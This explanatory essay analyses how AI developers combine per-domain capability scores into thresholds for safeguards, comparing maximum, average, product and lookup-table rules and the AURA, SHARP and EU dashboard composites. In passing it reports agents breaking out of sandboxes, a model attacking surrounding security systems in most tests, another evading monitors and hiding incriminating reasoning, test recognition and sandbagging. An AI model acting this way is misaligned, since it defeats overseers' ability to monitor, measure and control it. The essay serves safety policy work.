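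The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, has critical levels for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. It takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. Most domains have a single critical level, whereas OpenAI has two. The recommended security depends on the domain and is stricter for a model that could automate AI research than for one that could help with a cyberattack. Google DeepMind says it aims to balance reducing risk against access and innovation, which is easier when a finding in one domain doesn't automatically trigger the strictest measures for all of them.

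Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation in that version, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework. The domain covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The same highly persuasive model could therefore reach a critical level under Google DeepMind's framework and have no rating for that ability under OpenAI's.

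## Choosing a rule for AI capability thresholds

A developer writing a new framework could give each model one overall level, keep a separate level for each domain, or add tables for particular combinations of abilities. The choice depends mostly on what actions the level will trigger.

### Start from the safeguards

A thief who steals a model gets all its abilities, so the security of the weights should depend on the maximum level across domains. A filter that blocks requests about pathogens does nothing to prevent hacking, so it should depend only on the biology level.

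If one overall level triggered both cyber and biology safeguards, a model that was High only in cyber would get biology filters too, and these would refuse biologists' legitimate requests with no gain in safety. Safeguards hinder legitimate work even in the right domain. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, including for people doing defensive security work.

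One formula covers both cases if the developer takes the maximum separately for each safeguard:

$$R_k = \max_d \; r_k(L_d)$$

- $L_d$ is the model's level in domain *d*.
- $r_k(L_d)$ is how strong safeguard *k* has to be at that level, or zero if the domain doesn't call for it.
- $R_k$ is the strength the developer must provide.

For weight security, every domain has an entry. For the pathogen filter, only biology has one, so the maximum is simply the biology requirement. Four common safeguards sort out like this:

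| Safeguard | What it guards against | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Securing the weights | Theft of every ability at once | Maximum across domains |
| Filtering requests and answers | Misuse in one domain | A separate level for each domain |
| Monitoring the model's own actions | Unauthorised actions during any task | Maximum, or a table of combinations |
| Halting development | Harm that no existing safeguard can prevent | Maximum across domains |

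The table includes monitoring because OpenAI plans for severe cyber harm both from misuse and from a model that takes harmful actions nobody asked for. Such actions could happen inside the company and during work unrelated to hacking.

The developer's list should say at which stage each requirement applies, as well as how strong it must be. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sorts safeguards by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after external release. A model that is High only in biology needs misuse filters before the public can use it, but not necessarily while a few researchers are studying it.

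### Does "High" mean the same in biology and in cyber?

Taking the maximum for weight security assumes that High calls for equally strong security in every domain. OpenAI's 2025 framework does set the same security standard for all three of its categories, but the reasons behind the three thresholds are quite different:

- In biology and chemistry, High means that terrorist attacks with known agents become significantly more likely and more frequent.
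- In cybersecurity, it means that automation could multiply existing attacks and upset the balance between attackers and defenders.
- In AI self-improvement, it is an early milestone. OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on its safety and security investments by then, so that they are ready before a model reaches Critical.

The third threshold marks how much time is left to prepare, while the other two mark a direct danger, so the three may not all need the same level of security. Google DeepMind, for example, recommends tighter security at its AI research threshold than at its cyber threshold.

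The definitions also leave so much room for judgement that two careful teams could put the same model at different levels. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical blog post about the 2025 version, points out that the biology threshold doesn't specify whether a model has to enable 0.01% of novices to create a weapon or all of them. The cyber threshold requires "automating" attacks, although AI might help human hackers a great deal well before it automates anything.

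Defining a common amount of harm hasn't solved this. OpenAI's legal compliance framework sets the amount at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion from a single incident, while the 2025 framework sets it at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Yet Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons in the compliance framework describes the same ability as High in the 2025 framework, almost word for word. The same ability can hardly be the right threshold for two amounts of harm that differ by a factor of at least 40. It seems more likely that OpenAI chose the abilities first and uses the harm figures only to decide which domains to list.

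A developer can make the levels more comparable across domains by working backwards from the safeguard. For weight security, specialists in each domain can ask which attackers would want to steal the model and what they could do with it. If the biologists would defend against a foreign intelligence service and the cyber team only against criminals, High needs different security requirements in the two domains. The formula for $R_k$ allows this because it has a separate entry for each domain.

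### Capabilities that are dangerous together

Some abilities are much more dangerous in combination. OpenAI warns in its 2025 framework that a model with strong cyber skills and *long-range autonomy* might break out of its sandbox or evade monitoring, which would make every other risk harder for OpenAI to track and control. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough for a whole cyberattack without human direction.

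The framework lists long-range autonomy as a research category, with no High or Critical threshold of its own. The suggested response to it is an additional report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is also High or Critical in any tracked category. In table form, the provision looks like this:

| Highest tracked category | Without long-range autonomy | With long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
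| Below High | No extra safeguards | No extra safeguards |
| High | Safeguards for that category | The same, plus a misalignment report |
| Critical | Halt until adequate safeguards are specified | The same, plus a misalignment report |

Taking the maximum can't reproduce the table's last column. If autonomy has no level, it never enters the calculation. Even if autonomy were rated High, the maximum would still be High, the same as for a model that is skilled at hacking but can't work alone. The table needs only six cells and is monotone.

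It is unclear how far the provision binds OpenAI, because the framework calls it a "potential response". The framework separately requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of a model that is High in cyber. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says it is unclear whether that requirement applies to every such model or only to autonomous ones, and whether OpenAI will measure autonomy. The blogger also wishes that High self-improvement triggered misalignment safeguards inside the company. That seems sensible, since a model doing AI research has many opportunities to interfere with its successors.

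By September 2026 OpenAI was judging capabilities in combination. It explained in its system card for Astra that the model's cyber capabilities and its ability to act autonomously together required safeguards even for internal deployment.

Access is another dimension to combine with cyber skill. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the workloads that could combine advanced capabilities with tools, sensitive systems and networks. Multiplying the two ratings would make sense if access were fixed, since a model with no network connection can't attack anyone outside. But a model that is good at hacking can increase its own access by breaking out of its sandbox, as OpenAI's agents did, so a low access rating shouldn't cancel a high cyber rating.

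A developer can also define a combination of capabilities as a single domain. OpenAI's compliance framework has a "loss of control" domain, where Tier 2 describes a model that matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection. On a literal reading, this is a logical AND, so a model that evades every monitor but falls somewhat short of an expert stays at Tier 1. A table could give that model a level in between. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

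### One model under four rules

Suppose a developer scores models in four domains, with 100 as the threshold for High in each. Model X scores 50 in biology, 120 in cyber, 60 in self-improvement and 110 in long-range autonomy. Model Y has the same scores except in long-range autonomy, where it scores 20.

Under the maximum, mean and product rules, a developer whose model reaches High must secure the weights, filter requests in biology and cyber, and monitor the model's own actions. The lookup table sets a separate condition for each safeguard, and it requires monitoring only when cyber and autonomy are both High.

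| Rule | Model X | What it orders for X | Model Y | What it orders for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 120 | The whole package | 120 | The whole package |
| Mean | 85 | Nothing | 62.5 | Nothing |
| Product of scores divided by 100 (line at 1) | 0.396 | Nothing | 0.072 | Nothing |
| Lookup table | Cyber and autonomy High | Secure weights, cyber filters, monitoring | Cyber High | Secure weights, cyber filters |

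Using the maximum protects everyone, but it requires biology filters for two models that are only halfway to the biology threshold. It also gives X and Y the same level, so a developer who dropped monitoring from the package would save money on Y but leave X unmonitored.

Taking the mean of the domain scores triggers no action for X, even though X is above the threshold in two domains. Changing the weights could fix this, but if the other three domains shared the remaining weight equally, cyber would need at least 57% of the total. A model that was dangerous only in biology would then have to score far above the biology threshold to trigger any action.

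Multiplying the scores is worse. With X's other scores unchanged, its cyber score would have to reach 303 before the product reached 1. If Critical began at 200, X could be Critical in cyber and the rule would still require no safeguards, because X's biology score was mediocre.

The lookup table gives the most sensible rankings here, partly because its author already knew which combination to worry about. It has a gap just below the thresholds. A model scoring 95 in both cyber and autonomy would trigger no alert under either this table or the maximum rule, even though the two abilities together might be more dangerous than a cyber score of 105 alone. Adding a "near High" category would close the gap. With three categories in each of four domains, a full table would have 81 cells, so it is easier to use a nine-cell table for cyber and autonomy and keep the other domains separate.

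### AURA's weighted sum

Researchers have proposed several composite scores for AI risk. One of these, *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025), scores the individual actions of an AI agent, such as submitting a form, rather than the abilities of a model. It scores each dimension from 0 to 1, takes a weighted average and multiplies it by 100. Under its sample thresholds, the agent can go ahead if the score is below 30, needs a safeguard if it is between 30 and 60, and has to refer the decision to a human if it is 60 or higher.

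One suggested set of weights gives 50% to universal dimensions, 40% to industry-specific dimensions and 10% to risks unique to the action. A unique risk with the worst possible score would add at most 10 points, so it could never stop an action on its own.

Satta Chiris and Mishra recognise the problem and add a measure of how concentrated the risk is, equal to 200 times the weighted standard deviation of the scores, which also gives a scale from 0 to 100. If four equally weighted dimensions score 0.05 and a fifth scores 1, the average is only 24 but the concentration is 76. They recommend reviewing the outliers in such cases, but the sample thresholds would approve the action automatically because they use only the average.

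The concentration measure also gets weaker as dimensions are added. With one dimension at 1 and the rest at 0, it is 80 for five dimensions, 44 for 20 and 20 for 100. It also gives the same result for one dangerous dimension among safe ones as for one safe dimension among dangerous ones, because the standard deviation is the same in both cases. The highest single score doesn't have these problems and is easier to calculate.

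The paper's own example, a web agent about to create an account, shows the eclipsing. Consent scores 0.80 and autonomy 0.72, but the overall score is 58, just under the level for referring the action to a human. The outcome is still reasonable, because the agent has to confirm the email address with the user and verify their identity. AURA also allows separate rules that usually override the score, such as escalating whenever legal risk is medium or overall risk is high. Those rules serve the same purpose as a worst-dimension trigger, which suggests that the weighted sum isn't enough by itself.

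### SHARP's union of failures

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, measured social harms in the answers that 11 language models gave to 901 sensitive prompts. Three other language models acted as judges and scored each answer from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. SHARP combines the four scores with the "at least one occurs" formula and then takes a logarithm, so that each dimension's share is visible:

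$$L = -\sum_i \ln(1 - h_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is the score for dimension *i*. (The published version adds a tiny constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.) An answer with scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 gets 2.62, of which the first dimension contributes 88%. The score never eclipses a severe harm, because adding more harms can only raise it. But an answer with four scores of 0.5 gets 2.77, so four moderate problems outrank one severe one.

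The plain formula bunches bad results together near 1, and the logarithm spreads them out. On each model's worst 5% of prompts, ten of the 11 models scored between 0.96 and 1.00 with the plain formula, and between 3.50 and 8.40 on the logarithmic scale. But the logarithm also magnifies tiny differences near the top. Raising one dimension from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the total, as much as adding a new dimension scored at 0.9. A language model acting as a judge probably can't score answers that finely.

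Abhishek and colleagues treat their results as ordinal and recommend grouping models into tiers instead of ranking them strictly. They also suggest that an organisation could exclude every model whose score on its worst prompts exceeds a set tolerance. This is a sensible way to choose among existing models, but it gives little guidance on where to put a safety threshold, because a score of 4 doesn't correspond to any known amount of harm. Another panel of judges might also give different results, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the three judges and got the best score of the models tested.

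The study's most useful idea for capability thresholds is to look at the worst prompts as well as the average. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a slightly higher average risk than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.46 against 0.45) but a lower risk on its worst prompts (3.50 against 3.78). The gaps are small, but a dangerous ability could show up in only a few tests and almost disappear in an average.

### A dashboard for the EU Code of Practice

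The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists four systemic risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and scored each model's safety in each area from 0 to 100, where higher is safer.

The overall scores on the dashboard match the plain average of the four areas. xAI scores 59.6 overall, slightly above the Chinese developer Z.ai at 59.3. Both score lowest on manipulation, where xAI has 41.4 and Z.ai has 48.1, so ranking the companies by their weakest area would put Z.ai ahead of xAI.

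The dashboard's "worst-case" setting makes the test within each area stricter but doesn't change how the areas combine. For each test item, it takes the model's lowest score across several rewordings and simulated scenarios, then averages these lowest scores over the items. Scores fall by 14 to 37 points under this setting, so a model that behaves well on one wording may behave badly on another.

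Users can also move a slider that combines the safety score *s* with a measure of general capability *c*:

$$\text{score} = s^{1-w}(100 - c)^w$$

This is a weighted geometric mean of safety and inverse capability. At equal weights (*w* = 0.5), a model with safety 90 and capability 60 scores √(90 × 40) = 60, and a model with safety 40 and capability 10 also scores √(40 × 90) = 60. The models get the same score but need different precautions. The first behaves well but would be worth stealing, so its developer should secure the weights. The second can't do much but behaves badly, so its developer should work on its behaviour before making it more capable. Moving the slider slightly breaks the tie, and the direction determines which model looks safer.

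A less obvious problem with the formula is that a geometric mean is high only when both inputs are high, so a model needs both good behaviour and low capability to score well. For many kinds of harm, either one is enough to keep people safe. A model with safety 5 and capability 5 can barely do anything, yet it scores 22, while a model with 50 for both scores 50 and looks much safer. Multiplying the tendency to misbehave (100 − *s*) by capability would reverse that order.

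A thief or a determined user can strip away a model's good behaviour, which is a reason to mark down a capable, well-behaved model but not to give a weak one such a bad score. The formula also measures capability with a general index, so a model that is excellent at mathematics but poor at hacking loses as many points in cyber as one that is skilled at hacking.

Emmerson and colleagues don't claim to measure legal compliance or the whole of systemic risk. They built the slider to show users how much the assumptions matter. In a survey of 21 people who had tried the dashboard, 20 felt they understood what the score meant, but only 10 felt they understood what it didn't represent. That gap would be a serious problem if the score triggered any action.

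### Composites for trends, thresholds for action

Composites are good at showing trends and comparing models. If the errors in four domains are independent and equally large, the average has half the random error of a single score, so a steady rise shows up sooner. A composite also helps someone choosing between two dozen models narrow the list quickly.

Weighted averages are a poor choice for triggering safeguards. A developer could offset a dangerous rise in cyber capability by making the model's answers about chemistry safer, and when the average does cross a threshold, no one can tell from it which safeguard to add. The result also depends on weights that few people outside the company would know how to challenge.

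A sudden rise in the composite score could still prompt more testing in every domain, as long as a flat or falling score never cancels a requirement that one domain has triggered.

If good behaviour could offset dangerous abilities, a model's risk could be rated too low, as Astra's test results show. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built tests that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Multiplying cyber skill by this measured tendency would have given Astra a risk score of zero. OpenAI instead applied its strictest safeguards to Astra because of its capabilities. OpenAI also cautions that a model that never fails such tests may still be unreliable in other settings, partly because it may recognise that it is being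 tested.

### When the tests are uncertain

OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that testing should find an upper bound, and suggests adding a safety buffer that estimates how much better the model might do with better techniques and tests. The 2025 framework doesn't mention such a buffer, but OpenAI's later compliance framework includes safety margins and describes treating a model as over a threshold when the company can't rule out that it is.

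If no domain's true score exceeds its upper estimate, applying any monotone rule to the upper estimates gives an upper limit on the true overall level. Suppose the best estimates are 70 for biology and 90 for cyber, but specialists can only rule out scores above 110 for biology and 95 for cyber. A rule that takes the maximum gives 90 on the best estimates and 110 on the upper ones. With the upper estimates, biology sets the level because its tests are poor, although cyber has the higher best estimate. A better biology test might cost less than the extra safeguards.

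An average hides the doubt about biology. If two other domains have upper estimates of 50 and 45, the average of all four is 75.

Acting on upper estimates can also lead to permanent alarms. As models improve, they reach top scores on the easier tests, and the developer can rule out less and less. OpenAI notes that a low score on some tests can help show that a model is below a threshold, but a high score doesn't establish that the model has crossed it. A framework therefore needs three possible findings for each domain: ruled out, not ruled out, and confirmed. Measures that are easy to reverse, such as restricting network access or pausing some of the work, could start at "not ruled out". More disruptive measures could wait for confirmation, unless the possible harm is too great. OpenAI did roughly this with Astra, which it restricted in August while it continued testing.

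Sandbagging makes little sense as one more dimension in an average, because it can lower every other score at once. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. Suppose a model's sandbagging score rises by 50 points while it hides 20 points of ability in each of four other domains. The five-domain average falls by 6 points, because the sandbagging score adds 10 and the hidden ability removes 16. The developer should instead widen the safety margin in every domain where the model could be hiding ability.

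### Adding more domains

OpenAI's 2025 framework has three tracked categories and five research categories. A risk can become a tracked category only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria keep the list short, which limits false alarms when the highest-rated dimension sets the alert level, because every extra dimension adds more of them. But requiring a risk to be measurable can exclude a danger simply because nobody has worked out how to test for it.

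Adding a domain affects each rule differently. If Model X gets a fifth score, 20 for manipulation, its mean falls from 85 to 72 even though it is just as capable of hacking. The maximum stays at 120. A full table with three levels for each of OpenAI's eight categories would need 6,561 cells. Separate levels for each domain are the easiest to extend, because a new domain adds only one entry to the list for each safeguard it affects.

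The combinations are harder to keep up with, because eight categories form 28 pairs and a ninth would add eight more. Most pairs probably don't need a table. A pair is worth examining when one ability removes an obstacle that stops the other from doing harm, as autonomy does for hacking. OpenAI's definition of Critical for biology includes one such pair, since a model can meet it by using laboratory equipment to produce a biological threat without human intervention.

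The developer also has to publish enough for outsiders to check these combinations. OpenAI promises to publish test results for its tracked categories, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the promise doesn't cover research categories such as long-range autonomy. Outsiders could therefore learn that a model is High in cyber but not whether it also has long-range autonomy, which makes the cyber ability more dangerous.
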